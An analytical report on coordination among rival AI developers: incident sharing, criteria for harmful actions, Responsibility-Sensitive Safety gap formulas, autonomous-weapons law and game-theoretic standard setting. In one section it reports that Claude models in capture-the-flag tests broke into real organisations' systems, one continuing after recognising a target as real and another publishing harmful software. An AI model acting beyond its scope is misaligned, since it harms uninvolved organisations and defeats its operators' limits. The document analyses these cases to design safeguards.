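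The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using information available up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small incident-reporting pilot among willing countries, which would first agree on common categories of incident and on what to share (The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*).

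### Will firms confess to their rivals?

The main objection to any voluntary scheme is that a company would hand evidence to its competitors and to anyone who wants to sue it. TinyFish points out that a plaintiff's lawyer can demand the logs SAFE asks members to preserve. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, conceded to Tech.eu that some members will always ask whether sharing is best for their own company.

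The alliance replies that security teams already share information about attacks. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been very little pushback. But Nvidia launched the alliance, and it is easier to share news of an attack on oneself than to admit that one's own agent attacked somebody else. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google provide better evidence, because they all disclosed in 2026 that their AI had broken into other organisations, although they had no safe harbour.

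Those four cases had outside victims who might have found out anyway. Suppose a firm loses *D* if it reports an incident and *H* if it conceals the incident and it comes out later, which happens with probability *p*. A firm that considers only its own losses will report when *D* < *pH*. With *D* = 1 and *H* = 3, it will report a break-in that has a 90% chance of coming out, because 1 is less than 2.7, but not a near miss inside its own network that has a 5% chance, because 1 is more than 0.15. So the objection is probably wrong about serious break-ins and right about near misses, which Krell considers the most useful incidents to report.

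That near miss would be worth reporting only if the penalty for concealment were more than 20 or the cost of reporting were less than 0.15. A voluntary body has little power to impose such a penalty, but lawmakers could lower the cost of reporting, and the law covering American hospitals offers a model. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, the analysis a hospital sends to a listed safety organisation is generally privileged, so a plaintiff cannot obtain it, but the original medical records remain available to the court. A similar law for AI could protect what a firm tells SAFE while leaving its logs available to anyone its agent has harmed. It could follow NASA's exclusions by covering near misses but not break-ins.

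Members can do some of this without a law. They could give SAFE's findings only to firms that report, which would stop a firm from learning from others' incidents without reporting its own, though a firm could still send in trivial reports to keep its access. They could also let individual engineers report directly to a neutral body, as pilots do. An engineer who has watched an agent probe a boundary bears little of the company's legal cost and may be the only source of information about it besides the agent's logs.

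## Criteria for harmful targeting and harmful actions

A duty-desk engineer who traces an agent to their own firm still has to decide whether the agent is doing anything forbidden. SAFE's list of reportable events helps only after the firms have worked out what happened. Rival firms must be able to apply a criterion for harmful actions in the same way, while an agent, a car or a weapon is still selecting its next action.

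### Lists, scopes and limits

Competing developers can write a criterion as a *protected list* of things no system may act on, such as hospitals. They can also write an *authorisation test*, which lets a system act only on targets named in its *scope*, the written boundary of its task. Or they can set a *numerical limit*, such as a minimum gap between cars.

| Criterion | Example | Good at | Bad at |
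|---|---|---|---|
| Protected list | No agent may touch a hospital's network | Quick decisions, even between firms that agree on little else | Anything missing from the list |
| Authorisation test | A testing agent may act only on 12 named servers | Targets that nobody thought to protect | Vague scopes, and settings such as roads where nobody grants permission |
| Numerical limit | A car keeps at least 43 metres behind another | Breaches that outsiders can measure | Conditions that the number does not fit |

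A list of protected targets works only if systems can recognise them. A hospital's booking system may run on rented cloud servers next to a shop's, so the hospital has to keep its entry up to date. Criminals could also use a public list to find where an attack would do the most damage. A neutral registry could avoid this by confirming only whether a given address is protected and limiting how often anyone may check. A list of hospitals, power stations and water plants would also not have included Hugging Face.

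An authorisation test treats everything as off limits until its owner permits access. This suits computer networks, because an agent has no legitimate reason to access most of the systems it can reach. Permission must come from the system's owner, so a hospital can approve testing of its own software but not of the cloud company's equipment that the software runs on.

The three criteria catch different mistakes, so a safety-critical device may need all of them. An agreement on hospital agents could forbid any change to ventilators, let pumps accept orders only from agents the ward has authorised, and cap the hourly dose of each drug. In the infusion-pump example, the order came from an authorised agent and the pump misread one field, so only the cap could have stopped an overdose.

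### A following distance in numbers

The best-known numerical criterion for self-driving cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, begin with the legal duty to take reasonable care. No driver can guard against everything that others might do, so careful drivers assume a reasonable worst case. RSS turns that assumption into numbers. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is

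*d* = *v*₁ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*₁ + ρ*a*)²/(2*b*) − *v*₂²/(2*B*),

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols mean:

- *d*: the distance from the front of the rear car to the back of the car ahead
- *v*₁ and *v*₂: the speeds of the rear car and the car ahead
- ρ: the rear car's response time
- *a*: the most the rear car might accelerate during the response time
- *b*: the least the rear car will brake after that
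- *B*: the hardest the rear car assumes the car ahead might brake

The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance if it speeds up during its response time and then brakes only as hard as it has guaranteed. The last term is the distance the car ahead travels while braking as hard as possible.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 3 m/s² and *b* = 4 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 10 + 0.375 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s. It then needs 21.5²/8 = 57.8 metres to stop, for a total of 68.2 metres. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres, so the safe gap is 43 metres. If the car ahead can brake at only 6 m/s², it needs 33.3 metres to stop, so the safe gap is 35 metres.

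A car can end up too close to the car ahead without breaking the rule, for example when another car cuts in front of it. In RSS, this situation is defined as dangerous and requires a *proper response*. The rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during its response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If the cars collide, whichever car failed to respond properly is responsible under RSS. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following these rules never hits the car ahead, as long as that car does not reverse or brake harder than *B*.

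Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) suits competing developers because a car can apply the rule to each neighbouring car separately and obey the strictest result. The car has to measure its neighbours' positions and speeds, but it does not need access to their software.

### One formula, several gaps

Two robotaxi firms could adopt this formula and still disagree on the minimum gap, because the formula does not set a value for *B*. A firm that assumes 6 m/s² would follow 8 metres closer than a firm that assumes 8 m/s². If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly its minimum gap, a lane carries about 1,800 cars an hour under the first assumption and 1,500 under the second.

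If the car ahead does brake at 8 m/s², a rear car that left the smaller gap of 35 metres and then behaved as badly as the formula allows would hit it at about 8 m/s, or 29 km/h. Both firms' positions are defensible, since the firm that chose the smaller gap could answer that its brakes are much better than the guaranteed 4 m/s², and that at 6 m/s² its car would stop in time.

Regulators have not settled on a number either. IEEE (2022), the engineering association, found only two such assumptions in regulation. A German rule lets developers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a United Nations rule on automated lane-keeping classifies braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. The UN figure concerns the automated car's own braking, but IEEE treats it as a line between foreseeable and unforeseeable behaviour.

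| Hardest braking assumed of the car ahead | Safe gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| 5 m/s² (UN figure, borrowed for this purpose) | 28 m |
| 6 m/s² | 35 m |
| 8 m/s² | 43 m |
| 10 m/s² (German rule) | 48 m |
| No limit, as if the car ahead were a wall | 68 m |

IEEE's standard for such assumptions, IEEE 2846, lists what a developer must assume about other road users in each common driving situation, but does not set numerical values. For example, when one car follows another, the developer must assume some maximum braking by the car ahead, but the standard does not specify the amount. The assumption must cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

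This let competitors agree on a standard in 2022 without first agreeing on how cautious to be. A regulator can now ask every firm for its value of *B* and expect the firm to have considered the question. But *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) points out that IEEE 2846 does not prescribe how to assess conformity or how the car should behave, and does not guarantee that two conforming cars are safe together. The IEEE working group's page (*WG*) lists a 2024 companion document on how to find suitable values.

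The value can't be set from data alone. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) applied the IEEE method to drone footage of 1,124 vehicles on a university campus in Aachen. Across 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the lead vehicle never braked harder than 2.0 m/s². The published formula doesn't apply here because it assumes that *B* is larger than *b*, but calculating the same worst case directly gives a safe gap of about two metres at the campus limit of 50 km/h, which would be reckless. Drivers keep a gap in case the vehicle ahead makes an emergency stop, and apparently nobody made one in the footage, which covers less than three hours.

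*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) finds that variable conditions, such as changes in the road surface, make it hard for RSS to ensure safety without restricting the car too much. If rain cuts the rear car's guaranteed braking from 4 to 3 m/s² while the car ahead has better tyres and can still brake at 8 m/s², the safe gap grows from 43 to 62 metres.

Firms that disagree about the value of *B* need a procedure for settling the disagreement, but they can narrow it first. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a rear car cannot determine how well the car ahead brakes. However, a robotaxi can often recognise a rival's robotaxi, so the firms could publish the maximum braking of each model and use those figures instead of guesses. They would still need to guess for all other cars.

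### Three models and a real target

An AI agent on a network may not be able to tell a real company from a simulated one, whereas drivers can normally assume that the other cars on the road are real.

Anthropic began to review its own cybersecurity tests two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. In six runs, the models left the test setting and got into the real systems of three organisations, with four of the runs affecting the same one. Two of the organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

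Each test was a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions wrongly said that the model had no internet access, and they set no limits on where it could look. The models' written reasoning shows how each dealt with signs that a target was real.

| Model | Runs | Conclusion about the target | Next step |
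|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Real in all four runs, though in two it reasoned that the real company must belong to the exercise | Carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Simulated, after first noting that the same act on the real internet would be wrong | Published harmful software that 15 real systems ran |
| Unreleased research model | 1 | Simulated at first, then real, because the server had no connection to the exercise | Stopped |

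Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued, so better detection alone would not have been enough. Mythos 5 relied on poor evidence. It took the systems' 2026 date as a sign that they were staged, although a real system in 2026 shows the same date. It also did not recognise the certificate authorities, which vouch for secure connections, but they were genuine. The research model reached the right conclusion only after it had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one company's application.

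Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond more appropriately, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. Two of the models had only one affected run each, and the models faced different tests. The rate of six in 141,006 runs also does not measure how often the models misjudge a target, because most runs probably never came near a real one.

Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The false instructions support this, since a human tester told that everything was simulated might have made the same mistake for a while. The four Opus 4.7 runs support it less, because the behaviour continued after the false belief was gone.

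### Stop and ask

An agent that is unsure whether its next target belongs to an outsider should compare the harm of a break-in with the harm of a short delay, as it would when deciding whether to pause a suspect system. If a break-in does 1,000 times as much harm, the agent should stop and ask whenever the chance that the target belongs to an outsider is above 0.1%. That chance is far above the threshold when the agent has just found evidence that it is connected to the real internet. The agent does not need to estimate the chance well, because almost any real doubt is enough reason to stop.

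An agent can still argue itself out of doubt, as Mythos 5 did, so the rule should depend on a question that is easier to answer than whether the target is real. An agent can check whether its instructions name a system without knowing what that system is. Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed within bounds if the instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope.

The way a scope identifies systems also matters. In the Opus 4.7 runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real website, so a scope that listed targets by company name would have included the real website. The Mythos 5 run shows that a model's software can also reach systems the model did not target. The model published its software on a public registry, where anyone could download it, and 15 systems ran it.

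A scope rule that covers these cases could read:

1. Act only on systems that the scope lists by an address or key that the tester controls, with the owner's consent on file.
2. Treat every other system as out of scope, even if it looks simulated.
3. Before publishing to a service that others use, treat all its users as targets.
4. If anything suggests that a listed target is not what the scope describes, stop and ask a named person. No answer means no.

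The person who answers can give permission only for the firm's own systems. If the target might belong to a rival, only the rival can give permission, and the firm has to ask through the contact line. The rule also limits counterattacks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had stored files on an outside company's service, so a defender who attacked that service in response would have hit an uninvolved company.

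A network gateway should do most of the screening by blocking unlisted addresses without asking anyone, so that people see only requests for exceptions. Otherwise, agents may ask for approval too often. If each of 141,006 runs raised one question and a person spent two minutes on each, the answers would take 4,700 hours, and tired staff would start approving everything. A gateway also works on an agent that ignores its instructions. In *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security firm NyxLab, similarly says firms need to govern what authority an agent has and which actions need approval.

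The rule fits testing and hacking agents best. A shopping agent cannot list in advance every shop it may visit, so its scope would have to list the kinds of action it may take, such as reading public pages and paying up to a set amount.

### The defenders whom commercial models refused

Criteria for harmful actions can also block defenders. When Hugging Face began to analyse the July intrusion, its staff submitted the attacker's commands to leading commercial models for help interpreting them. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because, the company said, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

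In effect, the filters applied a protected list to content. Attack commands look similar whether the sender is planning an intrusion or responding to one, so a filter that checks only the text will block some defenders and let some attackers through. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, but it advises defenders to have their own capable model ready before an incident.

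An authorisation test would separate the two cases better. Developers could verify security teams in advance and give each a credential, like the delegated credentials agents carry, for analysing attacks on its own systems. The credential could permit explaining commands an attacker has already run but not writing new ones. An attacker could steal a credential, or pretend to defend a system to improve an attack on it. Short expiry times and a record of each use would limit the damage.

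Verifying defenders would be more useful if developers agreed to accept one shared credential. A hospital under attack should not have to verify itself with each developer in turn, and a shared credential would let it switch to another model if the first refused. Without an agreement, each developer has a reason to be strict, because it would be embarrassed if its model assisted an attack, while a defender it turns away usually goes elsewhere.

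### Why the law of targeting resists coding

SIPRI notes that people commonly describe *autonomous weapon systems* as weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. International humanitarian law, the law of war, already limits what any weapon may attack. Under the principle of *distinction*, the parties to a conflict must distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and may attack only the former. *Proportionality* forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Attackers must also take precautions, such as checking the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

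Under the principle of distinction, who and what is protected from attack can change during a battle. A school becomes a military objective if troops use it as a headquarters, and may stop being one when they leave. A civilian who picks up a rifle and joins the fighting loses protection for that time, while a soldier who surrenders gains it. In Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Laurent Gisel, who heads the weapons unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes a munition that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives onto it. The radar may stand on infrastructure that civilians also use, and the munition's sensors may identify the radar correctly without detecting what else is there.

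Distinction becomes harder as the time between activation and firing grows, because the target's status can change. Suppose there is a 1% chance each minute that the target surrenders, is injured or is joined by civilians. The chance that at least one of these has happened is about 10% after ten minutes and 45% after an hour. The 1% rate is invented, but the example shows why a limit on how long a weapon may search is one of the few numerical criteria that help with distinction.

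Proportionality is hard to code for a different reason. A program can estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, but the law doesn't specify how many deaths a given military advantage justifies, so commanders must judge each case. Militaries have used such estimates to decide who must approve a strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the defence secretary or the president had to approve American strikes that planners expected to kill about 30 or more civilians. Strikes on either side of that threshold could be lawful or unlawful.

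Two rival arms makers could therefore share a formula for proportionality, as car firms share RSS, and still reach opposite decisions because they had chosen different weights. Better data would not resolve the disagreement, since the weights express how much a civilian life counts against military advantage. *Statement by ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric* (Spoljaric, 2024) adds that users cannot judge whether civilian harm will be excessive if they do not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or where and when.

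Autonomous systems work in narrow conditions. Warships have long carried defences that fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. Gisel considers the risk relatively limited at sea, where the missiles have a recognisable signature. Humans also make terrible targeting errors, as the F-15 pilots did over Iraq in 1994, and better sensors could in time reduce some of the mistakes Gisel fears. But Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, says in Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) that better technology cannot fix the ethical problem of leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm. Hinds adds that a commander stays accountable for the use of force and that nobody can hold a machine accountable.

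The ICRC's own proposal avoids coding most of these judgments. It would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people, and restrict the rest to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and warships (ICRC, 2026). This excludes the school and the bridge, which become targets only through their use or location. Software can apply a list of permitted targets more reliably than a list of protected ones, though it would still have to detect a surrendering tank crew.

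The law also calls for restraint when in doubt. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions presumes that a person is a civilian if there is doubt about their status. A network agent can ask its operators and wait for an answer, but a weapon may be acting autonomously because jamming has cut it off from its operators. If it is in doubt and cannot ask them, it should not fire. Militaries may resist that rule because an enemy could then keep the weapon from firing by creating doubt.

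### Geneva and Shenzhen

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which makes decisions by consensus. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026), a draft from the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, repeated the bans on attacking civilians and civilian objects and required states to use autonomous weapons in line with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

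The experts finished their final report on 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the text still describes human control and judgment as legal requirements. But states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes, and the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, the properties an outsider could most easily test. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that "control" and "human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. States that accept the text can therefore still build quite different weapons.

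Many states nevertheless supported binding rules. Seventy of the states that had called for negotiations were parties to the convention, and they made up a majority of its members. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution that called for talks on an instrument. Before the convention's review conference met in November, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed that negotiations begin. At the conference, the United States proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines.

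In a compromise reached early on 21 November, parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), but did not commit to binding rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that government experts will recommend whether the result should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement and said the path to a treaty remained open, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The experts' previous mandate was to develop a set of elements for an instrument, and they will now develop the instrument itself. Even so, developers may have no agreed international criterion for autonomous targeting until 2028 or later.

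US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Presidents Trump and Xi had separately agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

Bessent's wording is too ambiguous to work as a criterion. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the agreement covers "any military decisions" in one phrase and "major military actions" in the next. A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. "Involved" could mean that a person approves each target or only that a person launches the operation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under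 pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people.

Arms makers cannot settle the law among themselves, and their own governments decide what weapons may do. Rival suppliers to allied forces could still agree on technical points that leave legal judgment to commanders. Their weapons could carry the same register of hospitals, stop searching for targets after a set time, respond to a common recall signal and hold fire when data conflict.

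### Effects or intent?

Any of these criteria can apply to what a system intended or to what it caused. Applying both tests to the same cases shows how they differ.

| Case | Breach if intent decides? | Breach if actual effects decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 publishes harmful software that its reasoning treats as part of a simulation | Probably not | Yes |
| An agent tries to break into a hospital and fails | Yes | No |
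| A pump misreads "authorised" and delivers a fatal dose | No | Yes |
| A robotaxi brakes for a child and the car behind hits it | No | Yes, if any part in the crash counts |

Under an intent test, the overdose and the published software would not count as harmful, although both had victims. The test also depends on evidence that rivals rarely have. Anthropic could classify its incidents because it had the models' written reasoning, while the affected organisations had only traces of a break-in. Even that reasoning may not show everything that led to an action. It is also unclear whose intent should count when the operator meant no harm, the instructions were false and the model continued after recognising a real target.

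An effects test can be applied without access to a rival's system, but under it a failed attack is excused, while a robotaxi that causes harm despite driving carefully is at fault. The test also can't guide a decision, because nobody knows the effects of an action before taking it.

Drafters can avoid most of these errors by asking what harm a careful operator would have foreseen from the action. Under this test, the failed attack counts as harmful and the robotaxi's action does not. Publishing the software also counts, because harm to strangers is a foreseeable result of putting harmful code on a public registry. Similarly, proportionality judges an attack by the harm expected beforehand, and the UN lane-keeping rule forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023)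 observes that these terms are open to interpretation because regulators have not quantified them.

Lists, scopes and limits settle much of the argument over whether a harm was foreseeable. If the agreement says that a dose above a set amount is dangerous, no firm can later claim that the harm was unforeseeable. An agent can also apply these criteria before it acts, and an outsider can check compliance afterwards without knowing what anyone intended.

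Actual effects should still trigger the duties to stop and to report, because a victim needs help whether or not anyone could have foreseen the harm. Intent should affect only the penalty, where the difference between a mistake and an attack on a rival matters a good deal. A firm that wants a lighter penalty should have to produce the logs, because it holds them.

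## Settling disagreements over standards

Two robotaxi firms can accept the same formula for a safe gap but put different numbers into it, so that one leaves 43 metres where the other leaves 35. They first need to work out what kind of disagreement they have, because a method that settles one kind can prolong another.

| Dispute | Example | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary convention | Which of two cars backs up on a flat street | Neither firm minds which answer wins | Publish any answer |
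| Who bears the cost | Whose message format both firms adopt | A firm would switch if somebody paid for the change | Share the cost or take turns |
| Evidence or values | How hard the car ahead might brake | A firm would refuse to switch even if paid | Collect data on the facts, and let a public body decide the values |

Two firms can settle an arbitrary convention with a coin toss, provided neither has built it into a product. Once one of them has, switching would cost it money, and the dispute becomes one about cost. Firms also have a reason to present a dispute about cost as one about evidence, since "this is unsafe" sounds better than "this is expensive". One way to tell the two apart is to ask each firm, before any data arrive, what result would change its position. A firm that can't name one probably isn't arguing about evidence.

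### When each firm wants its own standard

Suppose two drone firms have different formats for position messages, and each would have to rewrite its software to use the other's. A firm gets a payoff of 3 if both use its format and 2 if both use its rival's. If the formats differ, the drones can't read each other's messages and both firms get nothing.

| | B uses A's format | B uses B's format |
|---|---|---|
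| **A uses A's format** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses B's format** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Torges uses the same game, Bach or Stravinsky, to model developers choosing compatible systems. The firms have difficulty agreeing on a shared format, but unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, neither gains by abandoning it once both have adopted it.

If the firms choose at the same time without an agreement, the game has three equilibria. In two of them, both firms use the same format. In the third, the mixed equilibrium, each firm randomises so that the other expects the same payoff from either format. Let *q* be the probability that B picks A's format. A expects 3*q* from its own format and 2(1 − *q*) from B's, which are equal when *q* = 0.4. So each firm picks its own format 60% of the time and its rival's 40%. The formats match with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. Each firm expects 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which is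 less than the 2 it would get if both used its rival's format.

A lottery gives each firm 2.5 on average, but a firm may refuse it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that players may disagree about what would happen without a deal, and may misstate what they expect in order to get better terms. A firm that puts the chance of its rival giving way above 83% expects more than 2.5 from holding out. If both firms think so, neither will accept the lottery, even though at least one of them is wrong.

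Firms can also trade concessions, using A's format for position messages and B's for landing requests. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, warn that such trades can fail because one side has to rely on the other to return the favour later. The firms should therefore put both halves of the trade in one document that takes effect on one day.

If the winner pays the loser 0.5, each firm again gets 2.5. Payments help most when switching costs differ, because the firm with the lower cost can switch and the other can compensate it. But Farrell and Simcoe note that standards bodies discourage such payments. Payments between competitors raise antitrust concerns because consumers are seldom represented, and a firm might submit a weak proposal just to be paid to withdraw it. The winner could instead write the conversion software for the loser.

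When two firms use different formats, a neutral party, such as a university laboratory, can write a third. Both firms then have to rewrite their software, but neither has a head start. Torges mentions a version in which a third party builds a bargaining module and every developer adopts it because it works well.

Under mutual recognition, each firm keeps its own standard and accepts the other's. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists converters among the ways to make products work together. If a converter costs each firm *c*, each gets 3 − *c*, which beats the lottery when *c* is below 0.5. But the number of converters grows quickly with the number of formats. Five formats need 20 one-way converters, and any of them could mistranslate "passed an automatic check" as "a doctor signed this".

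Firms and regulators can recognise each other's certificates, but developers then tend to seek approval wherever it is easiest. In the *Cassis de Dijon* case of 1979, the European Court of Justice held that Germany could not keep out a French liqueur for containing less alcohol than German rules required. The court still allowed national rules that protect public health. A safety agreement needs a similar limit, a minimum standard that every recognised certificate must meet.

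### The more cautious value, and when caution does harm

When rival firms disagree over a number such as a following distance, they can agree that whenever their systems meet, both will use the more cautious value. Each firm keeps its own value within its fleet, so they don't have to settle on a single value. A new firm can join by publishing its own. If the two robotaxi firms have equal shares of a lane's traffic and their cars are in random order, the rule raises the average gap from 39 to 41 metres and lowers the lane's capacity by about 4%.

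A large firm could abuse this rule. If it runs 90% of the robotaxis, about 10% of its cars' encounters are with its small rival's cars, while 90% of the rival's encounters are with the large firm's. Announcing an extreme gap would slow the rival much more than the large firm. The agreement should therefore let a firm demand from others only the gap it uses between its own cars.

The rule also works only if everybody can tell which value is the cautious one. A low limit on a painkiller dose prevents overdoses but may leave a patient in severe pain. A drone carrying blood may never deliver it if it keeps too far from other drones. Two cars that each wait for the other to pass will block the street. Roboticists use the term "freezing robot problem" for a robot that stops because it rates every path as too risky.

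Stopping can kill someone who isn't in either vehicle, such as a patient who needs an ambulance. In cardiac arrest, the chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10% for each minute without resuscitation and defibrillation, so a two-minute jam in front of an ambulance can do far more harm than an extra eight metres of gap would prevent. As with the decision to pause a suspect system, a wider margin is worth keeping only if the expected harm it prevents exceeds the harm from delay. On an ordinary trip, the harm from delay is a few seconds of lost time.

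The agreement should therefore list the situations where the cautious value does not apply and set a separate rule for each. When an ambulance approaches, for example, stuck robotaxis could move closer together at walking pace to clear a lane. A dispatcher or hospital should declare the emergency, since firms would be as tempted to overstate urgency here as with drone flights.

### Agreeing on what would change a number

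When firms disagree over a standard, the more cautious value can apply while they collect evidence. Mengesha observes that firms that cannot agree on how likely a harm is can still disclose what they would do if particular signs of it appeared. Mengesha proposes a registry, run by a public authority, where developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators would file "if-then" plans for a library of scenarios. The plans would be dated and comparable, and a firm could forfeit a bond if it failed to act when the conditions in its own plan were met.

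The proposal is mainly about crises, but it could also be used to settle a disputed number. The firm that assumes gentler braking could commit to adopting the longer gap if pooled logs show cars ahead braking harder than 6 m/s² more than once in 100,000 kilometres. Its rival could commit to adopting the shorter gap if a year's logs show fewer such stops. The firms would then have an agreed test, even if they still disagreed about how often cars brake that hard. Mengesha expects resistance, because vague positions preserve a firm's bargaining power.

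Log data can't settle a dispute over values. Two firms may agree that a longer gap prevents one injury a year and adds 50,000 hours of delay across the city, and still disagree about whether to adopt it. The people on the street bear both the injuries and the delay, so their city or regulator should decide.

### Making a clash cheaper without choosing a winner

Some disputes will remain after all of these remedies, but firms can still make them less dangerous. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves every side at least as well off, however the dispute would have turned out. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert and each delegate the decision to a commission. The countries agree that neither commission may send an army, and that both must treat a clash of unarmed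 demands as if it were as bad as a war. The commissions should then bargain as they would have before, but nobody dies if bargaining fails.

The same payoffs apply when two firms' drones need the same hospital landing pad. Each drone's software either claims the pad or gives way.

| | B insists | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **A holds back** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both drones insist on priority, they converge on the pad and may crash. The firms can't agree on whose drone should have priority, but they can agree that the drones will settle it by radio from a safe distance. If both still insist, both fly home, and each firm gets a payoff of −1 instead of −3. The firms also instruct their software to keep scoring that outcome as −3.

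Without this instruction, the safety measure would cause more clashes and leave both firms worse off. In the symmetric equilibrium of the original game, each drone insists a quarter of the time, the drones clash in one encounter out of 16, and each firm's expected payoff is 0.75. If the software scores a clash at the new, smaller loss of 1, each drone insists half the time, they clash in one encounter out of four, and each firm's expected payoff falls to 0.5. If the software keeps the old score, the drones still insist a quarter of the time and each firm's expected payoff rises to 0.875.

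The firms don't need to know these probabilities. If the software behaves as it did before, the only change is that a clash does less harm, so neither firm can end up worse off.

That condition depends on two assumptions, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call very weak. The first is that the software never picks an option that is worse than another no matter what the rival does, and that removing such options does not change its choices. The second is that it plays two games with the same structure in the same way, even if the options have different names. The second assumption is doubtful for language models. In the lamp experiment by Hayler and colleagues, models read meanings into an arbitrary signal, so new names might change how they play.

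Each firm's instruction must also bind its software and apply only if the rival gives the same instruction. Otherwise, a firm could profit by telling its drone to fly straight to the pad.

A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, supports the idea but sets out several unsolved problems:

- A firm that expects clashes to be cheap may program its system to demand more. Rivals will want proof that its demands are the same as they would have been without the arrangement.
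- Firms may favour different improvements, such as flying home or waiting in a queue, and then have to bargain over those.
- An arrangement that beats the default may still be worse than something else entirely, such as a booking system for the pad.
- A firm may need to verify how a rival's software would have behaved in other circumstances, which is hard under limited inspection.

Newer work tries to ease the last problem. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) relies on commitments that others can verify afterward. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *token games*, the players commit to act on the result, then simultaneously reveal symbolic choices. The real payoffs keep the pattern of the original game, so nobody has to trust a rival's software to use a false score.

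Their example is a game of Chicken in which each player loses 9 in a clash. With binding actions and payments, every payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5, so each player loses only 2 in a clash. If one player insists and the other yields, the one who insists still gets 5, but the one who yields gets 3 instead of 1 because the other player pays them. In randomly generated games, allowing payments made such improvements substantially more common and larger. Between competing firms, those payments would again need an antitrust lawyer's approval.

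Systems can also look for a better outcome after talks fail. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a renegotiation approach in which each program starts with its usual strategy, and the programs switch to a better outcome only if those strategies would clash.

This is still mostly theory. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports, from informal experience, that current models reason poorly about these arrangements, so firms would have to build the arrangements in by hand.

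### How long committees take

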